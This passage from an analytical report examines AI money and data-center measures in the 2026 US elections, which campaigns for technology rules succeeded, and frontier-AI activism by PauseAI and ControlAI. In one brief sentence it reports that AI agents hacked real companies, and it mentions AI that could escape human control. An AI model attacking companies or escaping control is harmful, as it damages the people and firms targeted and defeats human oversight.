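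After the primary, the industry became more cautious. Sledge's analysis of federal records, published five days before the election, found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge's sources think the companies realized that their support had become a liability. A simpler explanation for some of this is that a group can cheaply earn a future member of Congress's goodwill by backing a sure winner. Either motive would lead a group to stay out of close races.

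The most that AI super PACs spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, which two groups linked to Leading the Future spent to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Over the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, less than the $106 million that food companies and their allies had spent to defeat four GMO labeling initiatives. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

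Most of the Republicans that either network, Public First or Leading the Future, supported in the closest races lost, including those backed by Public First, so party probably mattered far more than AI policy. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but if voters had been choosing on AI policy, its Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's.

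### A Democratic victory with many causes

By November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, with increases in 33 states, and no chamber had moved toward the Republicans. Their largest gains were in North Carolina, Indiana and Missouri. None of these states had a data center measure on the ballot that day, although some towns there had fought over projects. Voters' concerns included the cost of groceries and gas, corruption in the Trump administration and violence by immigration officers, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). AI probably decided few congressional races, if any.

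The data center votes, by contrast, did not result from the Democratic victory. A 77% majority is far larger than any party's national vote share, and many of the measures passed in Republican parts of Ohio and Kansas. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported charter amendments in ten Ohio cities and villages, and all of them passed.

Data centers may have helped some Democrats more than AI in general did. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made them central to his Senate campaign, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and won. In Georgia, anger about electricity bills helped Democrats win two seats in 2025 on the five-member commission that regulates utilities. They won a third in November 2026, taking control for the first time since 1996. Brown might have won on national issues alone. The Georgia races are a better test of whether data centers helped Democrats,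 because the commission decides what data centers and households pay for power, although Democrats there also benefited from a good year for their party.

Candidates had changed their positions before the election. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported in August that candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from projects their parties' leaders had courted for years. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants a statewide pause. So does Gina Hinojosa, who beat Greg Abbott in Texas after calling for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Both can turn local anger into state rules in 2027, in states that until recently competed for data centers.

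### What polls say about AI rules

Polls show large majorities in favor of AI regulation, though their questions differ considerably. *New Polling* is from the AI Policy Institute, the pro-regulation group that had surveyed Californians about SB 1047. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, cites the Navigator Research poll in the table below. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, asked three times in 2025 whether Congress should override state AI laws.

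| Pollster | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Americans | Building AI data centers in their own area | 70% opposed |
| Bowling Green State University, October 2026 | Ohioans | A temporary ban on new data centers | 71% in favor |
| Navigator Research, December 2025 | Americans | More regulation of AI | In favor by a net 48 points |
| AI Policy Institute | Voters in states with competitive Senate races | "Regulatory guardrails" or no regulation | 81% to 6% for guardrails |
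| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | 1,000 voters | Overriding state AI laws through the defense bill | About three to one against |

The AI Policy Institute's question is the most favorable to campaigners but the least useful to legislators, because it offered a choice between guardrails and nothing, and almost nobody in Congress publicly argues for nothing. Even Leading the Future says it wants a national rulebook, so a voter who agreed with that network could have chosen guardrails. The question about overriding state laws is more informative because it concerns a specific proposal that Congress had considered, and the responses went against the industry.

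A poll about AI also does not measure how much people care about it. Someone who wants strict rules for AI may still vote on the price of food, and in 2026 many did. In Culpepper's terms, data centers had become salient where companies were building them, but the details of frontier AI law, over which companies have the most influence, had not become salient anywhere.

Representative Lori Trahan interprets the election as a mandate for rules on AI, though she has an interest in that view as a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Huddleston and Gardner, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally skeptical of regulation, is more cautious. It distinguishes AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions and from the election's effect on policy debates.

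AI and its data centers were prominent in the campaign and decided the outcome of dozens of local measures, but there is little sign that they decided who controls Congress. The effect on policy could still be large, because Trahan's party will choose which bills reach the floor, and its members have seen the industry's best-funded network lose the competitive general election race on which it spent the most. The evidence supports Trahan's claim that most Americans favor regulating AI. But nobody asked voters about independent evaluators, reports of near misses or emergency powers to pause a model, which are the provisions her colleagues will have to negotiate.

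## What separated the campaigns that won binding rules from those that did not

Campaigners have mostly won binding rules when the person or body blocking them gave way or when another institution could act instead. The strength of public feeling has been a much poorer predictor of success.

The table compares 17 attempts to create a binding rule, 12 of which succeeded. A route around the main blocker means a second institution, such as a court or the voters, that could act when the first would not. The cost ratings are rough judgments. The last column lists the answers to the four questions in order.

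| Campaign | Trigger event | Ally in office | Route around the main blocker | Divided industry | Cost to companies | Adopted, kept, enforced, lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on GM crops | Mad cow disease, Dolly the sheep | Green ministers | National bans, blocking votes | Yes, supermarkets dropped GM food | High for seed firms | Yes, largely, yes, mostly |
| Vermont's GMO labels and the 2016 federal law | None | State legislators and governor | State law | Slightly | Moderate | Yes, partly, weakly, federal law only |
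| GDPR | Snowden's leaks | Reding and Albrecht | None | Yes | High | Yes, partly, unevenly, so far |
| California's privacy law | Cambridge Analytica | Hertzberg and Chau | Ballot initiative | No | Moderate | Yes, mostly, with small fines, so far |
| Illinois's biometric law | Pay By Touch bankruptcy | The bill's sponsor | Not needed | Hardly any industry yet | Low in 2008, high later | Yes, yes, through lawsuits, mostly |
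| Limits on Meta, 2026 | Facebook documents | State attorneys general | Courts | No | High | Yes, largely, too early, for ten years |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Molly Russell's death | Ministers | Not needed | No, but newspapers in favor | Moderate | Yes, partly, mostly on small firms, so far |
| Australia's age limit | None | Premiers, both main parties | Not needed | No, but newspapers in favor | Moderate | Yes, yes, weakly, so far |
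| Federal net neutrality rules, 2015 | 2014 court ruling | Obama and three commissioners | Agency instead of Congress | Yes, websites against providers | Moderate | Yes, yes, hardly, no |
| California's net neutrality law | Federal repeal | Wiener | State law | Yes | Moderate | Yes, yes, little, in doubt |
| California's SB 53 | None | Wiener and Newsom | Not needed | Yes, Anthropic in favor | Low | Yes, partly, too early, so far |
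| Local limits on data centers | None | Varied | Ballot measures | No | High | Yes, mostly, too early, uncertain |
| GMO label initiatives, 2012–2014 | None | Not needed | Ballot initiative | Slightly | Moderate | No |
| Federal privacy bills, 2022 and 2024 | None recent | Committee chairs, not House leaders | None | No | Moderate | No |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Facebook documents | Senators, not House leaders | None | Slightly, OpenAI in favor | High | No |
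| California's SB 1047 | None | Wiener, not Newsom | None | Slightly | High | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Attack on Hugging Face | Sponsors, not the Speaker | None | Slightly | Moderate | No |

### Which conditions hold up

Trigger events are a weak predictor of success. They preceded eight of the 12 successes and two of the five failures, a gap that means little with so few cases. The Facebook documents led to a settlement that binds Meta, but the Kids Online Safety Act, which grew out of the same documents, has not become law. No single scandal prompted Australia's age limit.

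Nearly every campaign had a political ally, including the ones that failed. The Kids Online Safety Act, for example, won 91 votes in the Senate. The failed bills lacked support from the officials who could still block them, who were the House leadership in Congress and the governor for SB 1047. This explanation is partly circular, because any bill that becomes law has got past everyone who could stop it. It is still useful for forecasting, since officials often reveal their position early. Speaker Mike Johnson was objecting to the Senate's text two years before the House passed its own version.

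The best-supported explanation is that winning campaigns had a way around whoever was blocking the rule. In 13 of the 17 cases, someone with the power to stop the rule opposed it or would not act. Eight of those campaigns had another route, and seven of them won a rule. The exception was the campaign for GMO labeling by ballot, where companies persuaded the voters. Of the five campaigns with no other route, only the one for the GDPR succeeded, and it did so because Snowden's leaks changed the minds of members of the European Parliament who had been leaning toward the companies.

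Direct votes also produced the largest estimated effects. By rough estimate, the 2018 initiative raised the chance of a California privacy law that year by at least 75 percentage points, and local petitions raised the chance of a limit on data centers by about 80 points. The parents' campaign for Britain's Online Safety Act raised the chance of that law by perhaps 15 points, because ministers had already promised one.

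A divided industry helped campaigners when the companies on their side were strong. In 2015, websites had about as much influence as internet providers, and European supermarkets mattered more to ministers than Monsanto did. Campaigners can also win without a split, as Mactaggart did in California against a fairly united opposition. A small split does not help them much. OpenAI's endorsement, for example, has not been enough to pass the Kids Online Safety Act.

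The cost of a demand matters mainly in combination with the other conditions. Six of the campaigns asked for something expensive. Of the four that succeeded, three had a way around the blocker, and neither of the two that failed had one. SB 53 didn't need one because it mostly required leading AI companies to do what they had already promised.

### Stopping a measure and creating one

The table omits some of the clearest victories for public pressure, such as the defeats of the 2012 copyright bills and the ten-year ban on state AI laws, because they prevented a law. Blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one.

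Defending the status quo is easy only when many people must approve a change. Opponents of the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were again trying to stop a change, and most voters agreed with them, but the repeal needed only three votes on a commission whose majority already wanted it.

### What bargaining removes

Companies have been most successful at removing provisions that would make them liable for harm. California's legislators dropped the general right to sue over privacy violations, the House dropped the duty of care for children, New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous AI models, and Congress replaced Vermont's fines for unlabeled food with a rule that has no fines. Requirements to publish information have survived more often, though sometimes in a weaker form.

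Liability provisions are probably dropped because a company can estimate what a label or a published safety framework will cost, but cannot know how many people will sue or what a jury will award. Legislators can also give up these provisions with little political risk, because few voters notice them.

Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law kept individuals' right to sue because few companies were paying attention yet. Data center measures stayed strict because residents often wrote the text themselves, and an initiative is hard to amend once it qualifies for the ballot. Campaigners who negotiate with a legislature are therefore likely to lose the most expensive provision unless they have a credible alternative, such as a ballot initiative.

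### Why some rules lasted

Rules have lasted longest where repealing them requires many people's agreement. The EU took four years to pass the GDPR, and the Commission now needs the approval of both the Parliament and the Council to loosen it. In the US, the votes of three FCC commissioners were enough to adopt or repeal the 2015 net neutrality rules.

A higher level of government can also override a rule. Congress overrode Vermont's labels after four weeks. Wen, Walker and Yue (2024), in *By the People and for the People*, count 130 local bans on ride-hailing in 64 American cities between 2009 and 2019. Companies such as Uber and Lyft responded by asking state legislatures to override the cities, and by 2019 ride-hailing was legal in 49 states. States could override local bans on data centers in the same way, although legislators may be slower to help such an unpopular industry.

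Rules that are expensive for companies face stronger efforts to reverse them. Illinois limited damages under its biometric law only after the potential damages had become very large, and Colorado replaced its AI discrimination law before any company had to comply. A rule may survive its first few years only because it costs companies little.

### Few cases, all of them famous

Seventeen cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Even if each condition were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and in practice the conditions tend to occur together. Britain and Australia both had governments that could pass a bill, newspapers in a commercial dispute with the platforms, bereaved parents, and few local technology jobs to lose, so nobody can tell from those two countries which of the four mattered most.

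The sample is also biased toward famous cases. A failed bill becomes famous only if it comes close to passing, so the table leaves out the far larger number that died without a hearing. A fair sample of campaigns would have a success rate far below 12 in 17. It might also show that powerful allies matter more than they appear to here, because the forgotten bills often had none.

The cases are also not independent. California passed SB 53 in response to the veto of SB 1047, and it passed its net neutrality law because the FCC had repealed the federal rules. Counting the cases separately overstates how much evidence there is.

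### Public opinion and policy on 1,779 questions

Studies of many issues avoid the bias that comes from examining only famous cases. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a specific policy change, then checked whether the federal government made the change within four years.

Policy changes often did not happen even when most of the public supported them. Those with a narrow majority in favor happened about 30% of the time, and those with 80% support happened about 43% of the time. Bashir (2015), a reanalysis of the data, found that changes favored by neither middle-income nor affluent Americans still happened 23% of the time, about 20 percentage points less often than those with 80% support. Among the 1,357 proposals on which at least one major interest group took a side,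 most groups opposed the change in 55% of cases and favored it in 36%.

The study became famous for a different conclusion, that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy. Gilens and Page estimated the views of people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, where household income was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also scored whether powerful interest groups leaned for or against each policy change. Each of the three predicted policy on its own. In a model that included all three, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while those for the affluent and for interest groups stayed high, at 0.76 and 0.56.

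The main difficulty is that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose views officials were following. The two groups' views correlated at 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had substantial influence and reported that their method missed it more than 20% of the time. That figure is unreliable because he kept only about 5% of the simulated datasets, and those had unusually weak links between citizens' views and policy. Without this filter and a step that shrank the effects he had built in, the method misses citizens' influence less than 1% of the time.

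Bashir's simpler and stronger point is that the middle-income group got its way 47% of the time on the 185 questions where it and the affluent took opposite sides, partly because it more often preferred no change, which is easier to get. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, calculated that about 20 outcomes, or 1.1% of the total, would have differed if the middle had done as well as the affluent on the policies each group strongly favored.

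Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, identifies an error in Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at questions where income groups differed by more than ten points. Enns split these questions into two sets: proposals that affluent people supported more than poor people did, and proposals that they supported less. Within each set, proposals with more support from the poor were more likely to pass. But the proposals that affluent people supported more passed more often overall, and because of how the sets were defined, these tended to have less support from the poor. Combining the sets canceled out the upward trend and made it look as if the poor had no influence, an example of Simpson's paradox.

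Correcting the error does not prove that the poor have influence. Enns simulated a world in which policy followed only the affluent, and the corrected method still showed the poor having influence because the income groups' views are so similar. The data therefore cannot show which income group officials listen to. When Enns treated the public as a whole and accounted for the positions of interest groups, public opinion predicted policy at least as well as business groups did (coefficients of 3.11 and 2.37, a difference not statistically significant).

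The most reasonable conclusion is that public opinion and business groups both affect American policy, and that the data don't support the claim that average citizens have no influence. Gilens and Page's study also measured public opinion rather than the organized pressure of a campaign. Their results for organized groups are more encouraging than their summary suggests. Mass-membership groups, such as unions and the retirees' organization AARP, did predict policy, with a coefficient of 0.24 compared with 0.43 for business groups. Individual groups of each kind had about equal influence, and business did better mainly because about twice as many of its groups took part in each fight.

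Opinion, income and interest groups together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Factors that mattered in the technology cases, such as who controlled the agenda and whether campaigners could go elsewhere, may explain some of the rest. The survey questions covered issues prominent enough for pollsters to ask about, so the study offers little evidence on the obscure wording that companies care about most.

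### What protests change

The effects of protests are hard to measure because protests are largest where people already agree with the protesters. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and three other economists, dealt with this by comparing places where it rained on April 15, 2009 with places where it stayed dry. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States that day, and one day's weather has nothing to do with local politics. Where it stayed dry, the rallies were bigger, the movement was stronger afterwards, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. Members of Congress from those districts also voted more conservatively. Each additional protester added well over one Republican vote.

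Protest can also backfire. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow found that Democrats gained votes in counties near nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s. Wasow also used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, and found that they probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans.

These are among the best estimates of what protest does, but rain falls on whole regions at once, so neighboring counties are not separate tests. The effects came through elections, and the Tea Party could work through one of the two main parties. Campaigners for technology rules have seldom held rallies on that scale or had a major party to work through, and voters rarely choose a candidate because of data privacy. The Tea Party result is therefore good evidence that protest can change who holds office and how they vote, but only indirect evidence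 that it can produce a particular regulation.

The effect of protest also depends on the stage of lawmaking. *It takes more than mass protests to drive change* (Waikar, 2019) describes research in which Scott Ganz and Sarah Soule examined every House hearing on species and forest protection from 1988 to 2014. Soule says that legislators look to protests early on to learn what constituents care about, then turn to organizations with expertise when writing the text. At the later stages, environmental groups had more influence than other kinds of interest group.

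Environmental groups may be unusual because many employ scientists and committees choose whom to invite. But the finding fits the technology cases, in which European Digital Rights drafted amendments to the GDPR and the groups that sponsored SB 53 helped write it.

### Bad press and platforms' own rules

Companies sometimes change their behavior in response to criticism without being legally required to. To test this, researchers collected 19,560 articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that 26 American and British news outlets published between 2005 and the start of 2021. Software classified about a third of the articles as negative, most of them about Facebook. The researchers then compared the coverage with 252 changes the companies made to their terms of service, community guidelines and privacy policies from 2007 onward.

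Sustained negative coverage predicted these changes. For each one-unit rise in the negative coverage accumulated since a platform's last change, a new change was about 6% more likely. The association was strongest in the first three months and lasted about 32 weeks. Coverage that criticized a platform's policies did not predict changes better than negative coverage in general, and the companies' profits made no difference. Surprisingly, news about possible government action was associated with fewer changes. Perhaps companies prefer to wait when they expect a law, but the researchers did not test this.

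The study controlled for total coverage and for changes at rival platforms, but an outside event could still have caused both the bad press and the new policy. It also counted all policy changes equally, whether they weakened or protected users' privacy.

A company can reverse its own voluntary changes, so even a real improvement is not a binding rule. In October 2020, after months of criticism over misinformation, Facebook said it would stop running political advertisements once the polls closed in the US election. It lifted the ban in March 2021.

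### When companies mobilize their users

Technology companies can also use the public against regulation. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen, a political scientist at MIT, call this "platform power". The theory, as described by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, where Culpepper teaches, is that once enough people rely on a service, politicians hesitate to regulate it for fear of annoying them, even if the company never lobbies. Culpepper and Thelen found that parliaments, which depend on voters, were less likely to challenge platforms than regulators such as the EU's competition authority were.

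Public attention to an issue does not always help the public. People are both consumers who want cheap rides and citizens who want companies to pay tax, and politicians respond to whichever role is on people's minds. In Denmark, opponents of Uber campaigned on tax evasion and the welfare state, which encouraged people to think as taxpayers. The Cambridge Analytica scandal led Facebook's users to see their interests as different from the company's, because they learned that it had allowed others to exploit them.

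Wen and colleagues tested what happened when Uber and Lyft sent messages through their apps asking riders to sign petitions for legalization. They compared US states from 2012 to 2019 and measured the strictness of each state's law by counting how many of four safety measures opposed by the companies it required: extra insurance, fingerprint checks, commercial licenses for drivers, and annual vehicle inspections by an outside party.

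| Company tactic | Legalization | Strictness of safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Asking users to petition the state | More than four times as likely | About 75% higher |
| Hiring more lobbyists (a typical increase) | Almost 50% more likely | About 20% lower |

Mobilizing riders helped the companies legalize their rides, which riders also wanted. But it was also associated with stricter safety rules, which riders wanted and the companies did not. Lobbying, which happens out of public view, helped the companies get what they wanted on both legalization and safety rules. This strongly supports the theory of quiet politics, because the companies themselves had drawn public attention to the issue and still lost some control over the result. The companies may have noticed this, since their petitions peaked in 2015 and then became rare, while the number of lobbyists they hired kept growing.

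The cause of this pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. Mobilization was associated with stricter rules only where riders could edit the message before sending it, which suggests that some riders asked for more than the companies intended. The association was also stronger in states with closely contested legislatures and more news about passenger safety. But companies chose where to mobilize, and may have chosen states where a hard fight over safety was already likely. To correct for this, Wen and colleagues used protests by Airbnb hosts to predict where ride-hailing companies would mobilize. However, the same politically active states might have regulated both industries strictly, and the researchers do not claim to have proved causation.

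Companies can also fail to win over the public. *Saving the internet?* (Kemmerling, 2024) examines the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, which made platforms responsible for removing material that infringed copyright. Parliament passed it even though YouTube ran advertisements against it, several editions of Wikipedia went offline in protest, and more than five million people signed a petition opposing it.

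Kemmerling compared Germany and France using newspaper articles and tweets. In Germany, up to 100,000 people demonstrated, and news coverage and legislators' tweets turned against the directive after the last round of online protests. In France, the same protests failed, and legislators' tweets became more favorable to the directive. French newspapers had already been more critical of large technology companies. French publishers and studios were also smaller, which made the supporters' campaign about poorly paid artists more believable there. In Germany, opponents could portray the directive as a gift to the large publisher Axel Springer.

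A comparison of two countries cannot show which of these differences mattered most, and tweets do not show how people would vote. But the comparison explains why the tactics that killed the American copyright bills in 2012 failed in Europe in 2019. Platforms can reach more people than almost any campaign group, but after the scandals in between, they could no longer assume that their users would side with them.

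## How far citizens can shape safety requirements for frontier AI

Citizens have restrained technologies before, and those cases are the main evidence on whether they could restrain AI. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) looked beyond GM crops and found six technologies that resembled AI in who was developing them, how much money and strategic advantage were at stake, and why people wanted them stopped. Harrison estimated how eleven decisions about these technologies would have differed without protest, defined broadly to include public advocacy.

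| Decision | Percentage points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment related to cooling the planet with reflective particles | 30–60 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British experiment | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons program, 1960s | 1–15 |
| President Reagan's turn toward arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
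| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Tighter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Germany's nuclear power phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, chemicals that destroy ozone, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Europe's freeze on new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |

Harrison spent only two to five hours on each case, reading accounts of what happened, weighing rival causes and then estimating a range for protest's influence. In Germany, for example, huge protests followed the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima in Japan, and Chancellor Merkel was losing ground to the Greens in state elections. But an earlier government had already decided to phase out nuclear power, so Harrison attributed the phase-out only partly to protest. Harrison lowered the estimate for SPICE because the lead scientist blamed its cancellation on a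 conflict of interest over a patent. The GM crop figure comes from a separate and much longer study.

### Problems with the estimates

Harrison's first version overstated the effect of protest because it subtracted the probability of the decision without protest from 100%, as if protest had made the outcome certain. Jobst Heitzig, a commenter, pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain. If protests raised a decision's chance from 40% to 60% and it then happened, the original method would put their effect at 60 percentage points instead of 20. Harrison accepted the correction and redefined the figures as the difference between the probabilities with and without protest. But the post does not give both probabilities for each case, so readers cannot check the subtraction.

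Selection is a bigger problem, because the list includes only cases where someone did restrain the technology. The midpoints of the eleven ranges average about 23 points. If there were two equally serious campaigns that had no effect for every one on the list, the average would drop to about 8. The two estimates for international agreements, which a worldwide pause on AI would need, average about 8 without that adjustment.

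Mikhail Samin, another commenter, objected that AI differs from all these technologies because its developers might spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and governments see it as uniquely important to their competitiveness. He thought AI was closer to railroads than to CFCs, and that only a clear scientific consensus on the danger could change this. He also feared that politicians responding to public anger would pass the wrong rules.

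Harrison replied that the money was not unusual. Biotechnology companies had spent more than $140 million on US lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and German energy companies had about €73 billion in extra profits at stake when Merkel reversed course. Samin answered that the whole US technology industry had spent $957 million on lobbying in 2023, with AI accounting for only part of it. That is a large sum, but far below tens of billions. The AI super PACs' $79 million in the 2026 elections also fits Harrison's view better than Samin's. But AI companies could still spend much more. Harrison's comparison used valuations of about $30 billion for OpenAI and about $5 billion for Anthropic, and both are now worth many times as much.

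Samin's point about strategic importance is stronger. Harrison agreed that AI may matter more strategically than the other technologies, while noting that Reagan pursued arms control against the advice of his national security officials. Harrison also saw few allies in office for a pause and thought AI protests could more plausibly raise awareness than achieve one.

### PauseAI and the London marches

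PauseAI, which wants an international pause on developing more powerful AI, is the best-known protest group on frontier AI. Joseph Miller, who directs its British branch, told Foot (2026) that two people came to its first London protest, held outside Google DeepMind in 2023. On February 28, 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called this the largest protest yet to focus on AI and said the marchers wanted chief executives to publicly support a pause.

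In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a PauseAI leader lists safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art and human dignity among the marchers' concerns. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition asked the government to support a global pause on frontier research and to hold citizens' assemblies with binding decisions.

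The campaign got a trigger event in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and was leaving Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views. Scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI backed Coxon's warning and a Pentagon official dismissed it, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. News that AI agents had hacked companies was spreading at the same time, and Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI within days.

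Few citizens have joined street protests over AI. PauseAI's largest rally, on November 21, drew about 1,000 people, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Two weeks later, hundreds joined a London march organized by the climate group Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull The Plug. The march's demands were broader than PauseAI's. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug mentions misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centers, and asks for more democratic oversight, but does not mention extinction.

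American protests have been smaller. About two dozen people demonstrated at a technology conference in San Francisco in September (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). A similar number gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office the next month (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). But the October protest was part of a walkout across 50 cities and campuses organized by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded in August. If the unions commit members and money, Irreplaceable could grow much larger than PauseAI.

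None of these protests has yet produced a binding rule, though they may have affected what ministers say. In September Louise Haigh, the British prime minister's deputy, said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing the technology, but she was not referring to the marchers.

### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, meets legislators one at a time. It began these meetings in Britain in December 2024, with about three staff members assigned to the work and no contacts in Parliament. By May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, which describes superintelligence as a security threat and asks for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Of these, 93 sat in the Westminster Parliament and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

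An assessment of ControlAI's campaign found that it recruited unusually fast for its size compared with eight other campaigns. The assessment was co-written by lgonza, who disclosed a conflict of interest as a member of a group that works with ControlAI. It reports that about half the politicians who did not already support ControlAI signed after a meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, which the assessment credits with only five to ten signatures. So most of ControlAI's success came from a few professional advocates who explained the issue in person, and little from mass pressure.

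The most successful campaign in the comparison was the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 to call for a law to cut Britain's carbon emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their members of Parliament, and 412 members signed a motion of support. Eighteen months after the launch, the government announced a climate bill, which became law in 2008. Signing a motion is easy for a politician, and most people already accepted that climate change was a problem. Still, the Big Ask prompted 20 times as many letters as ControlAI's campaign did emails.

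ControlAI has got proposals introduced in Parliament. In March 2026 the Labour member Alex Sobel and others tabled an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says it could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, with possible prison sentences. Private member's bills like this one rarely become law without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

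ControlAI has almost no access to the ministers who could give that support. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 through 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Some of those meetings will have been routine. The 125 signatures have not yet persuaded the government, which controls most of Parliament's time.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a similar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition written by a member of the public, says the bill would create a cabinet-level agency and pause advanced AI development until there are safety standards. The petition had 271 signatures, compared with the roughly 629,000 that Mactaggart's campaign submitted for its privacy initiative in one state,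 though other supporters of the bill will have contacted Congress in other ways.

### Employees and executives who want rules

People inside AI companies have asked for some of the same things. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. About as many people signed the letter as marched in PauseAI's largest rally, but the signers could describe the work firsthand, and companies need their skills.

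In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, PauseAI's central demand.

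Support from executives makes a law easier to pass, as Anthropic's endorsement did for SB 53. But executives also influence what a law says, and they have reason to prefer duties that their own companies can afford. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Sacks is not a neutral critic, because he opposes most AI regulation, but the risk is real. Citizens are most useful on issues that executives have no reason to push for, such as liability.

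Insider pressure also makes it harder to tell how much citizens influenced a law. If Congress passes a law in 2027 that places evaluators inside companies, Amodei's proposal, Representative Trahan's revised bill and public concern will all have contributed. So far, neither insiders nor citizens have won a federal rule.

### What makes AI easier or harder than the earlier cases

Public opinion favors the campaigners. In a 2023 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60% of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). The poll is old and ControlAI paid for it, but American polls from 2025 and 2026 also show support for regulation. Europeans were far less united against GM crops when their governments stopped approving them. However, GM crops offered shoppers almost nothing, whereas many people now use AI every day, and politicians may hesitate to take away something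 voters like. That concern matters little for safety plans and audits, which users would never notice. Miller argues that even a pause would be easier to accept than climate policy, because people could keep the AI they already have.

Rivalry with China makes a pause in AI development much harder than the CFC bans were. Harrison cites an estimate that limiting CFCs would have brought the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country had joined. Many American officials think that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, China would take the lead. Reporting rules are easier to defend, since a company can publish a safety plan without slowing down.

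The demands are also technical. A ban on superintelligence would require regulators to recognize a system that could escape human control before anyone had built it. Legislation is slow compared with AI development. The GDPR took four years to pass, while new AI models come out every few months. Harrison suggests that the best time for AI protests may have been the 2010s, when universities led the research and had less money at stake.

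AI campaigners may have an advantage over many earlier campaigns because further trigger events are likely. Since July 2026 the public has learned that AI systems attacked real companies and that researchers inside the leading labs fear extinction. Harrison found that a trigger event need not be a catastrophe, and that groups that had organized beforehand were best placed to use one. PauseAI had prepared for three years before September. A disaster that killed people would be a much stronger trigger, but it would also prompt officials to act without any campaign.

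### Five estimates for the end of 2028

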